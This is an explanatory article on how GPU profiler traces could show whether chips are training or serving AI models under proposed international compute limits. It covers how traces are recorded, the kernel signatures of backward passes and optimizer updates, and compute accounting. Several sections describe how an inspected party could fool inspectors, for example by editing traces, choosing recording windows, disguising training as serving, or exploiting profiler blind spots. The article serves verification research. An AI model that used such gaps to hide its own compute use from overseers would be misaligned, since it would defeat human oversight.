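# Profiler traces as evidence of AI training or serving

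## What a profiler trace is and what an inspector would ask of it

A profiler is software that records what a program does while it runs and how long each part takes. In machine learning, most of the work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once), and a profiler trace is a timed list of the work each GPU did. Engineers use traces to find out why a job runs slowly. For example, *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025) compares timelines from NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, for jobs on one, two, three and four GPUs. Several proposed international agreements would restrict the training of new AI models but allow people to run existing ones. A trace could serve as evidence of which activity took place, because training and running a model leave different records.

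The excerpt below is invented, and its names are simplified. It shows one of eight GPUs training a language model together and omits hundreds of rows between those printed. Times are measured from the start of the training step.

| Start (ms) | Kernel | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | attention_forward | 1.4 |
| 3.3 | matmul_bf16 | 1.6 |
| 296.0 | matmul_bf16 | 1.6 |
| 307.0 | attention_backward | 3.6 |
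| 312.1 | reduce_scatter | 1.3 |
| 824.0 | adamw_update | 9.6 |

Each row records one kernel, a single program launched on a GPU. Programmers usually launch kernels indirectly, by calling a machine-learning framework's functions, such as a linear layer. These functions are called operators, and each one launches one or more kernels.

The row at 1.2 ms is attention, the part of a language model in which each token (a word or a piece of one) uses information from the tokens before it. The row at 3.3 ms multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both belong to the forward pass, which computes the model's outputs from its inputs. The rows at 296 and 307 ms belong to the backward pass, which then goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the model's error would change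 if that weight changed slightly. The matrix multiplication has the same name in both passes, so a reader can tell which pass it belongs to only from its place in the sequence.

At 312.1 ms the GPUs start a reduce-scatter, which is a collective (a communication operation that a group of GPUs carries out together). It adds up the gradients from all eight GPUs and leaves each GPU with an eighth of the sums. The last row is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights (AdamW is a common choice). The next step then repeats the same pattern.

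Serving means running a finished model for its users, which requires only forward passes. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. It then generates the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, in a phase called decode. Attention uses data called keys and values for every earlier token. The server stores these in a key-value cache, and each decode step reads the cache and adds one entry. Serving a model spread over several GPUs also uses collectives, so a collective alone does not indicate training.

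### The example model and its GPU

One model supplies the worked numbers from here on. It has 8 billion weights in 32 layers and a width of 4,096, meaning that 4,096 numbers represent each token as it passes through a layer. This is the shape of Meta's Llama 3 8B, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it, with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values). *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the configuration of the successor Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same shape, and gives each head a dimension of 128 and each weight 16 bits. At two bytes apiece the weights fill 16 GB. Every token adds one key and one value, per head and per layer, to the cache:

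2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

A conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore occupies about 1.1 GB.

The GPU is the SXM version of NVIDIA's H100. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, it has 80 GB of memory, which it can read at 3.35 TB per second. The datasheet also lists a rate of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second (TFLOP/s), with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparse matrices, where the hardware skips half of the multiplications. The rate for ordinary dense matrices is half that, 989 TFLOP/s.

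These two rates set minimum durations for the operations in a trace. Suppose the multiplication at 3.3 ms in the excerpt takes 8,192 tokens through one of the model's larger matrices, of 4,096 by 14,336. That requires 2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 14,336 operations, or about 9.6 × 10¹¹, which would take 0.97 ms at the peak rate. The recorded duration of 1.6 ms corresponds to about 60% of the peak rate, which is plausible. A row showing 0.5 ms could not be that multiplication in 16-bit dense arithmetic. Memory bandwidth sets a similar limit in decode. Reading 16 GB of weights once takes 4.8 ms, so one GPU that holds the whole model cannot finish a decode step faster than that.

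### The inspection problem

The most detailed draft of an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban would start at 10²³. Running existing models would stay legal, and monitors would first work out whether chips are running old models or training new ones.

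A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training the example model, with its 8 billion weights, on that many tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is below the threshold for the ban but far above the one for monitoring.

Not every proposal distinguishes training from serving. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would set legally binding limits on computation and oversee both the training and running of AI systems. Under such rules, an inspector would care more about the amount of computation than its type. For domestic regulation, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could already tell regulators both a job's type, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used, mostly from data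 they have anyway. Details such as the training data would require access to the customer's code and data.

The inspected party, the company or state that runs the machines, may want to mislead inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the adversary is a well-resourced state and note that training and other AI work consist of the same basic arithmetic. They think such a state could easily deceive inspectors who rely on coarse measures such as power draw. It can accept running its training 20% slower if that makes the training look like serving.

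More recent experiments have had better results with coarse measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single H200, a GPU closely related to the H100, and separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from their classifier's training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) attempts the same separation with device readings that NVIDIA's management software always provides. If power measurements can do this, the case for requesting traces depends on what their extra detail adds. A trace lists individual operations, so an inspector can see a gradient exchange or an optimizer update directly, whereas a classifier infers it from the pattern of power draw. The inspector can also use the sizes and durations of the kernels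 to estimate how much work was done.

A profiler trace is detailed, but it is harder to trust than a measurement of the GPU's supply current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier owns the current probe and the inspected party cannot touch it, but the inspected party controls all the software on the GPU, which would include an ordinary profiler.

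Even an unfalsified trace does not settle whether a workload is permitted. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods", including reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning spends much of its machine time generating text, which looks like decode in a trace. Some search methods never compute a gradient, so their traces would contain no backward pass. An optimizer update does show that training took place, but their draft allows training below 10²² operations without permission.

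### Compute accounting

Nobody could examine every operation in a large data centre. Compute accounting is the way round this. The inspected party keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector checks the entries by whatever methods are available, and the party then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. At the full dense 16-bit rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of that total. Real runs are less efficient. The Llama 3 team reached 38–43% of peak when training its largest model, and at 40% the same run would take 9.8% of the total. But an inspector who wants to exclude a violation has to assume that a cheater would run efficiently, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers at twice the 16-bit rate,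 which halves the requirement to about 140,000 chip-hours, or 2%. At the 8-bit rate, reaching the 10²³ limit on further training of old models would take 0.2%.

The gaps also add up over time. A site that left 1% of its chip-hours unexplained every month would pass 140,000 unexplained chip-hours within two months. A training run can pause and resume, and it can also be spread over several sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training.

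An inspector would use a trace to check an entry in the register. Suppose the register lists 512 GPUs as serving a certain model for a week, or about 86,000 chip-hours. Traces from windows within that week (a window is the time one sampled trace covers) could support or contradict that claim. Scher and Thiergart discuss methods for the same job that include re-running part of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust, letting inspectors read the code, and limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips so that they cannot take part in a large training run. The bandwidth limit applies the whole time it is in place, whatever the chips are doing, while a trace supports a claim only about particular chips in a particular window. Extending that claim to the rest of the week takes further argument.

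During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they perform more operations than the declared job requires. Scher and Thiergart note that a cheat might hide other work in the difference. One advantage of a complete trace is that it would list each repeated kernel, so the inspector could check the extra operations rather than assume they were legitimate.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into checking that declared uses of compute are compliant and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Traces can help with both inside a known data centre, but they can't help find hidden data centres.

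### Whether any agreement or law requires traces

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not require profiler traces, and it is only a proposal. They write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Its article on verifying chip use lists inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of workloads and the re-running of declared work. The list is open-ended, so a technical body could add traces later, most naturally to support a declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories, and none of its categories is profiler traces. Baker and colleagues come closest, suggesting that security features built into AI chips could make the chips "log traces of their activities" for confidential analysis. Such a log would be protected, unlike the output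 of a profiler that the inspected party runs itself. However, they expect such mechanisms to remain open to circumvention until the research behind them has advanced substantially.

No agreement in force appears to require profiler traces. This is less certain for national law, because reporting rules differ between countries and change quickly. Heim and colleagues took as their case study the American rules under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Those rules concerned the identity of foreign customers and reports of large training runs, and did not mention kernel-level records.

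Arms control offers a precedent for handing over technical records. Scher and colleagues recount that under the START I treaty, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, the United States and Russia shared nearly all the telemetry from their missile tests, along with any playback equipment and format information needed to read it. But the other side could also pick up missile telemetry by radio, whereas a GPU trace stays inside the data centre until the inspected party exports it.

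### Reading, authenticity and coverage

An inspector with a trace in hand has three things to settle, and they can fail independently.

Reading a trace means determining what work its records correspond to, assuming they are accurate. Training normally appears as backward kernels and optimizer updates, and serving as prefill and decode. A compiler can obscure these signs by merging many operators into one fused kernel, which appears under a single name and duration instead of one for each operator.

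A trace is authentic if the listed work really ran on those chips at those times and nothing has been removed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for claims about large-scale computing to be reliable and externally verifiable. A trace from the inspected party is at first only another claim, because the party could have edited it, although a careless edit may leave inconsistent durations or memory totals. An inspector who watched the trace being recorded would be much better placed to judge its authenticity, and might keep it as a reference for later monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this with power readings taken during temporary access to the code.

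Coverage is how much machine time the trace provides evidence about. Ten seconds from eight GPUs is 80 GPU-seconds, about three billionths of a month's GPU time at the 10,000-GPU site above. A site could produce a genuine serving trace of that length while running a large training job in the next row of racks. How much the trace proves about the remaining machine time depends almost entirely on who chose the window and whether the inspected party knew of the choice in advance.

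The strength of a trace as evidence also depends on whether it shows training or only serving. A party under a training ban has little reason to fake an optimizer update, so an inspector can usually believe a trace that shows one, and a single window is enough reason to start asking how large the run is. An honest party and a cheat would both hand over a trace that shows only serving, so it is useful evidence only if the inspector has independent grounds for trusting the record and the choice of window.

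## How a trace is recorded

A trace combines records from several pieces of software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, logs the operators. A library from the GPU's manufacturer logs the launches and the kernels, and the profiler joins the two sets using shared identifiers. The source of a record matters to an inspector because an operator's name shows only which function the framework ran, while a kernel's duration normally comes from timestamps taken on the GPU.

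### From the Python call to the file

The excerpt in the previous section has a matrix multiplication at 3.3 ms that applies a linear layer to 8,192 tokens. In the model's Python code, that layer is a single call. The call makes PyTorch run the operator `aten::linear`, which runs `aten::mm`, the matrix multiplication operator (aten is PyTorch's library of basic operators). While the profiler is on, PyTorch records when each operator starts and ends on the CPU.

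`aten::mm` selects a kernel and passes it to a launch function in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The launch function places the kernel in a queue, called a stream, and returns within a few microseconds, usually before the GPU starts running it. The CPU can run well ahead of the GPU, so a trace needs separate records for the launch and the execution.

Both come from CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface, a library that runs inside the same process as the model. CUPTI gives the launch and the kernel the same number, called a correlation identifier. To link them to the operator, Kineto, the part of PyTorch's profiler that handles CUPTI, gives each operator its own number. Kineto pushes that number onto a stack that CUPTI keeps for each CPU thread when the operator starts, and removes it when the operator ends. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, a chapter of the CUPTI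 guide, any CUDA call made while the stack holds a number produces an extra record. According to NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityExternalCorrelation*, this record chiefly contains the number from the stack and the call's correlation identifier. Kineto can then trace a kernel back to its launch, and from there to `aten::mm`. The start and end times show that `aten::mm` ran inside `aten::linear`.

Finally, Kineto merges everything into a text file in JSON, a common data format, which the Chrome browser's trace viewer can display.

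On AMD's GPUs, the roctracer library or its successor, ROCprofiler-SDK, serves the same purpose as CUPTI. The records are similar enough for one tool to handle both makes. *PASTA* (Lin, Jeon and Zhou, 2026) collects kernel, memory and synchronization events from NVIDIA and AMD GPUs through a single interface.

### The fields of a saved event

The table shows the three main records for this multiplication, with invented values and a simplified layout. Times are in microseconds, as in the file.

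| Field | Operator | Launch call | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | cpu_op | cuda_runtime | kernel |
| Name | aten::mm | cudaLaunchKernel | matmul_bf16 |
| Start | 900 | 918 | 3,300 |
| Duration | 30 | 6 | 1,600 |
| Location | CPU thread 4120 | CPU thread 4120 | GPU 0, stream 7 |
| External id | 5021 | 5021 | 5021 |
| Correlation | – | 88134 | 88134 |
| Sequence number | 1207 | – | – |
| Input shapes | 8192 × 4096 and 4096 × 14336 | – | – |
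| Calling code | model.py, line 212 | – | – |
| Grid | – | – | 64 × 56 blocks |

The input shapes and the calling code are optional, and PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020) lists both as off by default, along with memory allocations and estimates of the number of arithmetic operations. Those estimates come from a formula for matrix multiplications and two-dimensional convolutions, not from measurement. A default trace therefore has names, times and identifiers but no shapes, so an inspector cannot use it to repeat the previous section's check on the 1.6 ms duration.

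A reader can sometimes still infer the matrix size from the grid, which is the number of blocks into which the GPU divides a kernel's work. If each block computes a tile of 128 by 256 results, then 64 × 56 blocks cover an output of 8,192 by 14,336. But some modern kernels launch a fixed number of blocks that each process many tiles, so the grid doesn't depend on the matrix size.

Recording shapes can also change the run. According to PyTorch's documentation, it makes the profiler hold references to tensors (the arrays that operators work on) for longer than usual, which can block some optimizations and cause extra copies. An inspection protocol would need to specify these settings in advance so that a trace taken during monitoring can be compared with an earlier one.

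The sequence number connects the forward and backward passes. When PyTorch runs an operator whose gradient it will need later, it creates an object to compute that gradient, gives the object a number from a running counter, and includes the number in the forward operator's record. When the backward pass reaches the layer, PyTorch logs an operator called `MmBackward0` with the same number, 1207. That operator runs `aten::mm` again, normally twice, to compute the gradients for the layer's input and weights. The kernels may all have the same name, but the operator records show which pass each kernel belongs to.

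PyTorch saves sequence numbers by default, but only while gradient recording is on. Serving software normally turns gradient recording off to save memory, so operators in a serving trace usually have no sequence number. A sequence number is weak evidence of training, since a program can leave gradient recording on and never run a backward pass.

### Which software writes each record

| Record | Written by | On by default |
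|---|---|---|
| Operator names and times | PyTorch | Yes |
| Sequence numbers | PyTorch | Yes, while gradient recording is on |
| Input shapes and calling code | PyTorch | No |
| Tensor allocations | PyTorch | No |
| Estimated arithmetic operations | PyTorch, from a formula | No |
| Launch calls | CUPTI, on the CPU | Yes |
| Kernels and memory copies | CUPTI, normally with times from the GPU | Yes |
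| Link from operator to launch | CUPTI, with a number that PyTorch supplies | Yes |
| Free-text metadata | The code being profiled | No |

The division between PyTorch and CUPTI is especially important for memory. PyTorch takes large blocks of GPU memory from CUDA and allocates pieces of them to tensors itself. Lin and colleagues explain that the vendor's interfaces show only the large blocks, so their tool, PASTA, needs callbacks from the framework to follow individual tensors. A user must also insert annotations by hand for PASTA to mark the boundary between the forward and backward passes, because the GPU does not distinguish between training phases.

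Labels are only as informative as the program that supplied them. In the sample program from eunomia-dev's *CUPTI External Correlation Tutorial*, the programmer chooses the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and has the program print them as "initialization", "execution" and "cleanup". CUPTI accurately records which calls ran under each number, but it cannot check that the names describe those calls correctly. PyTorch's profiler likewise lets users add any metadata to the trace file.

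Kernel times are harder to misread, though they also depend on software. On the H100 and other GPUs older than NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, CUPTI surrounds kernels with extra instructions that record the time. Blackwell chips have a dedicated circuit for this, the Hardware Event System, which NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI describe as more accurate. At release, the system did not work under confidential computing, a mode that isolates and encrypts a GPU's work, but NVIDIA expected to remove that limit. NVIDIA's *CUPTI Activity API* lists a function that lets the profiling program supply its own timestamps.

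Recorded times vary even when no one has falsified them. Chu and Li (2026), in *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*, report that a GPU's clock speed typically shifts by 5–15% between recordings made minutes or hours apart, depending on temperature and power draw, so they lock the clock before comparing durations. If the clock was not locked, an inspector should not treat a 10% difference between two traces of the same kernel as a sign that the work changed.

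### What other recorders add

PyTorch's profiler records operators, which makes its traces convenient to read, but it covers only the process in which it runs. An eight-GPU training job usually runs as eight processes, so it produces eight files.

NVIDIA's Nsight Systems also records CUDA launches and kernels, and it works on programs that don't use PyTorch. On its own, though, it doesn't record operators, so a matrix multiplication might appear only as `cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_128x32_tn`, an example from Chu and Li. Programs can add the missing information with NVTX ranges, which are labels that mark a stretch of CPU time. NVIDIA's *User Guide* for Nsight Systems lists an option that adds these ranges to PyTorch functions automatically, with or without shapes. Another option adds the calls and events of NVIDIA's communication library to the trace.

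A CUDA graph is a stored sequence of kernels that a program launches with one call. Serving software often uses graphs to avoid hundreds of separate launches for each decode step. By default, Nsight Systems records a graph as a single entry, so a whole decode step may occupy one row, which could mislead a reader. A separate setting records every kernel in the graph, but NVIDIA warns that it "may cause significant runtime overhead". PyTorch's profiler lists the individual kernels but links them all to the one graph launch, so the trace no longer shows which operator each kernel came from.

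Nsight Compute reads hardware counters for each kernel, such as bytes moved or tensor-core activity, but does not record the framework's operators. Chu and Li had it run the entire workload between four and eight times to collect a full set of 20 counters. Those counts describe repetitions of the job rather than its original execution, which is a problem if an inspector needs to know what happened on a particular past date.

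Some researchers combine the tools by matching kernels across their recordings. Delestrac, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-level Analysis of GPU Utilization in ML Training Workloads*, matched kernels in a framework trace to kernels in an Nsight Compute report by comparing names, launch dimensions, durations and memory use. Chu and Li instead match kernels by name and order, pairing a kernel's first run in one recording with its first run in the other. Their method works only if the program launches the same kernels in the same order each time. They attributed 95–100% of kernel time to operators in two compiled workloads, one of them GPT-2, but more than 85% remained unattributed for a recurrent network that ran inside a closed NVIDIA library. A genuine trace can therefore contain a lot of GPU work that isn't linked to a named operator.

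Running two recorders at once can also fail, because CUPTI traditionally accepts only one profiling program, or subscriber, per process. Chu and Li found that Nsight Systems displaced PyTorch's profiler, which then produced a file with no entries and gave no error message. Conversely, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Nsight Systems warn that it cannot trace CUDA activity in a program that is itself using CUPTI, such as some versions of TensorFlow. An inspector who adds an independent recorder to the inspected party's process could therefore get an empty trace from a busy GPU. Newer versions ease the problem, and NVIDIA's notes for CUDA 13.5 describe a mode for several subscribers.

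### Tracing driver calls from the operating system

Another approach is to record from outside the process. The Linux facility eBPF runs small programs inside the operating system whenever a chosen function runs. *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF* (Gogela, Linux Plumbers Conference 2025) presents a tool that attaches such programs to NVIDIA's driver. The tool records the order, frequency and timing of driver calls and turns them into an "execution fingerprint" for each workload.

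Gogela tested the method on training, inference and cryptocurrency mining, and claims that it identifies them "with high accuracy". The abstract does not give an accuracy figure or the number of models tested, or mention any attempt to disguise one workload as another. Until someone publishes those results, the claim justifies studying the method but not relying on it.

This approach cannot observe ordinary kernel launches, because the part of NVIDIA's driver inside the process writes the command directly to the GPU's queue without going through the operating system. The operating system does receive calls for other tasks, such as setting up a process on the GPU and allocating memory. A fingerprint built from these calls would be much coarser than a list of kernels, and closer to the device readings that other researchers have used to detect training.

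The tool's advantage is that it can watch every process on a machine, whatever framework the process uses, without changes to the program. If a PyTorch trace showed one serving process on a GPU but the tool recorded driver calls from a second process, an inspector would have reason to ask what else was running. However, the inspected party normally controls the operating system too, so both records would come from the same source unless the inspector had secured the machine.

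### Window length, overhead and file size

Engineers usually record short windows. The example schedule in PyTorch's documentation skips one step, uses the next to warm up the profiler and records the two after that. In the training run from the excerpt, where a step takes a little over 0.83 seconds, that schedule would record about 1.7 seconds. Delestrac and colleagues recorded a single training iteration, the first whose duration had settled. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Is there any method to split Nsight Systems (.nsys-rep) file?* advises that a couple of instances of a repeating pattern are enough.

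That advice suits an engineer, who already knows that the remaining steps are much the same. An inspector can't assume this.

Longer recordings run into practical limits. *Nsys memory usage*, a post by mahmood.nt on the same forum, describes a 7.3 GB file from a run of about four and a half hours on one consumer GPU, or about 450 kB per second. Opening the file used up 128 GB of memory and 32 GB of swap space. The reply was that Nsight Systems generally does not support runs longer than five minutes, which is 0.05% of a week.

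Language-model serving can produce trace data much faster because each decode step is so short. Suppose the example model launches ten kernels in each of its 32 layers and takes 4.8 ms per step, the minimum time needed to read its weights. It would then launch about 67,000 kernels per second. With two records per kernel (one for the launch and one for the execution) and an assumed 400 bytes per record, the uncompressed file would grow by about 53 MB per second, or 16 GB in five minutes, not counting operator records.

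NVIDIA's *User Guide* warns of "significant runtime overhead" for tracking memory use, recording the calling code and tracing inside CUDA graphs, but gives no percentages. The slowdown depends heavily on the workload, because tracing adds some CPU work to each kernel launch. A large matrix multiplication that runs for 1.6 ms can hide a few extra microseconds of this work, but a 10-microsecond decode kernel can't. An inspector who wants to compare traced and untraced performance would have to measure the slowdown on the declared workload.

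### What the recorder misses

The largest gap in a trace is activity from other processes. By default, Nsight Systems records one program and the processes it starts. It also has a "system-wide" setting for CUDA activity, but NVIDIA notes that this covers only processes that the same user launches after recording begins. A training job that was already running, or that belonged to another user account, would not appear in the trace. An inspector could easily assume from the setting's name that it records all CUDA activity on the machine.

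The trace also omits everything outside the recording window, and it may omit some activity inside it. PyTorch lets the user turn the recording of CUDA activity off and on partway through, or keep only selected types of record, such as memory copies. If the profiler records several windows in a row, its standard export function saves only the last. Another setting stops the processing of a large trace after a time limit and returns partial results. These are ordinary conveniences for engineers, but any of them can leave evidence out of the trace even if nobody edits the file afterwards.

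Records can also be lost by accident. CUPTI writes them into memory buffers that the profiling program must supply, and NVIDIA suggests a size of 1 to 10 MB for each. If the program doesn't supply an empty buffer in time, CUPTI drops records. CUPTI counts the dropped records, and the profiling program can request that count. An inspector should ask for it with the trace, because without it a gap in the kernel rows could mean either an idle GPU or lost data. Correlation identifiers help a little, because a launch whose kernel record is missing has an identifier that appears only once, but they don't help if both records are missing.

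Bugs in the profiling tools also cause errors in traces. The bugs NVIDIA lists as fixed in CUDA 13.5 include kernel timestamps of zero and a memory operation that CUPTI reported as a kernel. An impossible value is a reason to investigate, but the inspector would need the software versions to tell a known bug from tampering.

An ordinary trace records when a kernel starts and ends but nothing in between, so it does not contain the numbers the kernel read, the instructions it ran or the result. Specialized tools can record events inside a kernel. Lin and colleagues list events as small as a single memory access, but recording at that level produces enormous amounts of data. They report that their method, which analyses the data on the GPU itself, is up to 13,000 times faster than conventional tools. Few inspected parties would accept the slowdown from conventional tools on machines serving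 customers, so an inspector will usually have to infer what a kernel did from its name, size, duration and the events around it.

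## What a training step looks like in a trace

Every training step has a forward pass and a backward pass, and most steps end with an optimizer update. Kernel names help distinguish these phases, but they depend on the software and are easy to change. The amount of arithmetic in each phase is harder to change, because it depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens.

### Why the backward pass costs twice as much

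The derivation here follows How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook. A linear layer multiplies its input X, which has one row per token, by a matrix of weights W:

Y = XW

Suppose there are *T* tokens, and *W* has *a* rows and *b* columns. Each of the *T* × *b* numbers in *Y* takes *a* multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes about 2*Tab* operations. Since *W* holds *N* = *ab* weights, the forward pass takes about 2*NT* operations.

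The backward pass reaches this layer with a matrix G. It has the same shape as Y and holds the gradient of the loss (the measure of the model's error) for each number in Y. Two products follow, in which ᵀ means that rows and columns change places:

gradient for the weights = XᵀG

gradient for the input = GWᵀ

The optimizer uses the weight gradient to update W, and the input gradient becomes G for the preceding layer. Both products combine the same three dimensions (T, a and b), so each takes 2NT operations and the backward pass takes 4NT. Adding the forward pass's 2NT gives the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the same split to estimate training compute.

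The table below shows the three products for the 4,096 by 14,336 layer in the excerpt, with 8,192 tokens. Its last column again assumes tiles of 128 by 256 results.

| Product | Matrices multiplied | Result | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8192 × 4096 and 4096 × 14336 | 8192 × 14336 | 3,584 |
| Input gradient | 8192 × 14336 and 14336 × 4096 | 8192 × 4096 | 1,024 |
| Weight gradient | 4096 × 8192 and 8192 × 14336 | 4096 × 14336 | 1,792 |

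Each takes 9.6 × 10¹¹ operations, so their durations should be similar and will not tell them apart. Their dimensions help, but not always. *Demystifying BERT* (Pati, Aga and colleagues, 2021) lists the corresponding dimensions for BERT, a language model from 2018. In BERT, as in the example model, one layer widens the data and a later one narrows it. The widening layer's input gradient has the same dimensions as the narrowing layer's forward product, so a row with those dimensions could come from the forward or the backward pass.

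The weight gradient is more distinctive. It sums over the tokens, and its result has the shape of a weight matrix instead of one row per token. A linear layer in a serving job never computes a product like this. If the trace includes input shapes, the weight gradient is the product to look for. If it doesn't, the block counts may still distinguish the three products, provided the kernel launches one block per tile.

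Attention has to be counted separately because its matrix products involve no weights. The forward pass has two products: queries by keys to get scores, then scores by values. The backward pass needs four to compute gradients, and FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, adds a fifth by recomputing the scores instead of storing them. The backward pass therefore has 2.5 times as many products as the forward pass. In the excerpt, the backward attention kernel takes 3.6 ms and the forward one 1.4 ms, a ratio of 2.6. For sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 15% to the example model's forward arithmetic if the kernel skips pairs in which a token would attend to a later one. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention overtakes the weight products at a sequence length of about eight times the model's width, which would be roughly 33,000 tokens here.

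### The kernels in order

*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) divides the forward pass through each layer of Llama 3 8B into 17 operations. The attention half begins with normalization, which rescales the numbers for each token. A matrix product then creates the queries, keys and values, and several short kernels rearrange them and encode each token's position. The attention kernel runs next, followed by another matrix product and an addition. The second half normalizes again, runs three large matrix products with short elementwise kernels between them, and ends with another addition.

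After the last layer, one more matrix product gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the loss kernels compare those scores with the token that came next. Developers also compute the loss when they evaluate a finished model, so these kernels do not prove that training took place.

The names below, for kernels from every phase, are typical of PyTorch and FlashAttention-2, and other software uses different ones.

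| Phase | Work | Typical kernel name |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Attention | `flash_fwd_kernel` |
| Loss | Comparison with the correct tokens | `nll_loss_forward_reduce_cuda_kernel_2d` |
| Backward | Preparation for attention gradients | `flash_bwd_dot_do_o_kernel` |
| Backward | Attention gradients | `flash_bwd_dq_dk_dv_...` |
| Backward | Normalization gradients | `layer_norm_grad_input_kernel` |
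| Clipping | Size of the gradients | `multi_tensor_apply_kernel` with `LpNormFunctor` |
| Update | Adam | `multi_tensor_apply_kernel` with `FusedAdamMathFunctor` |

The preparation kernel is short, but it has no role in serving. It multiplies attention's output by the gradient of that output, element by element, and adds up the results for each token. How To Scale Your Model explains the algebra that lets this sum replace a much longer one over every earlier token.

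Most large training jobs also clip their gradients. The GPUs compute the norm, or overall size, of all the gradients and scale them down if it exceeds a limit. No weight can change until the norm is available, and the norm depends on the last gradient of the backward pass, so with clipping on, every update kernel should start after all the backward kernels have finished. Pati and colleagues describe the same constraint for LAMB, an optimizer that always uses the norm.

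Adam, the optimizer behind AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight w: m for the gradient g, and v for its square. Without some minor corrections, the update is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, η sets the step size, and ε prevents division by zero. The update takes only about a dozen operations per weight, so the GPU spends nearly all of its time reading and writing memory.

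The number of update kernels varies widely with the software. *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) profiled a PyTorch model that finds extreme weather in climate images. The model launched about 800 kernels in the forward pass, 1,570 in the backward pass and 2,709 in the update. Memory speed limited all of the update kernels. The multi-tensor kernels in the table each handle many weight matrices at once, so a recent trace may contain only a few dozen update kernels. PyTorch adds a label such as `Optimizer.step#AdamW.step` to the CPU records, but only for optimizers that use its standard optimizer class.

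### Timing the example model

Suppose each of eight H100s processes 16,384 tokens per step and sustains 400 TFLOP/s. This throughput is 40% of the dense 16-bit peak, similar to the utilization achieved in training Llama 3.

Forward: 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 16,384 = 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.66 s

Backward: twice as many operations, or 1.31 s

This estimate for the update assumes that the job stores gradients, weights and both averages as 32-bit numbers (training usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights beside the 16-bit one). For each weight, Adam reads four numbers and writes three back, a total of 28 bytes. If the eight GPUs divide the update evenly, each handles a billion weights and moves 28 GB, which takes 8.4 ms at the full memory rate of 3.35 TB per second. The corresponding row in the excerpt lasts 9.6 ms, which implies 87% of the full rate.

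The step takes 1.97 s, and the update is 0.4% of it. The estimate leaves out attention's own matrix products and assumes that communication between GPUs fully overlaps with computation. It also counts the half billion weights in the input table, which the model looks up instead of multiplying. These simplifications could shift the times by 10 or 20%, but they would not make the update a large part of the step.

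The size of the model hardly affects this share, because both the arithmetic and the update grow in proportion to N. Dividing the update time by the time for the two passes gives:

28R / (6TKM)

R is the arithmetic rate, T is the number of tokens per GPU per step, K is the number of GPUs sharing the update, and M is the memory rate. The update therefore stands out most when a job processes few tokens per step and each GPU updates the entire model.

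### Measured steps

Kurzynski and colleagues measured the same model shape on eight of AMD's MI300X GPUs, with up to 16,384 tokens per GPU. Matrix products took about 60% of the forward and backward time. The backward pass was the longest phase, and the optimizer update took only a marginal share of the time. The update took equally long when they changed the batch size or the sequence length, as expected if its duration depends only on the number of weights.

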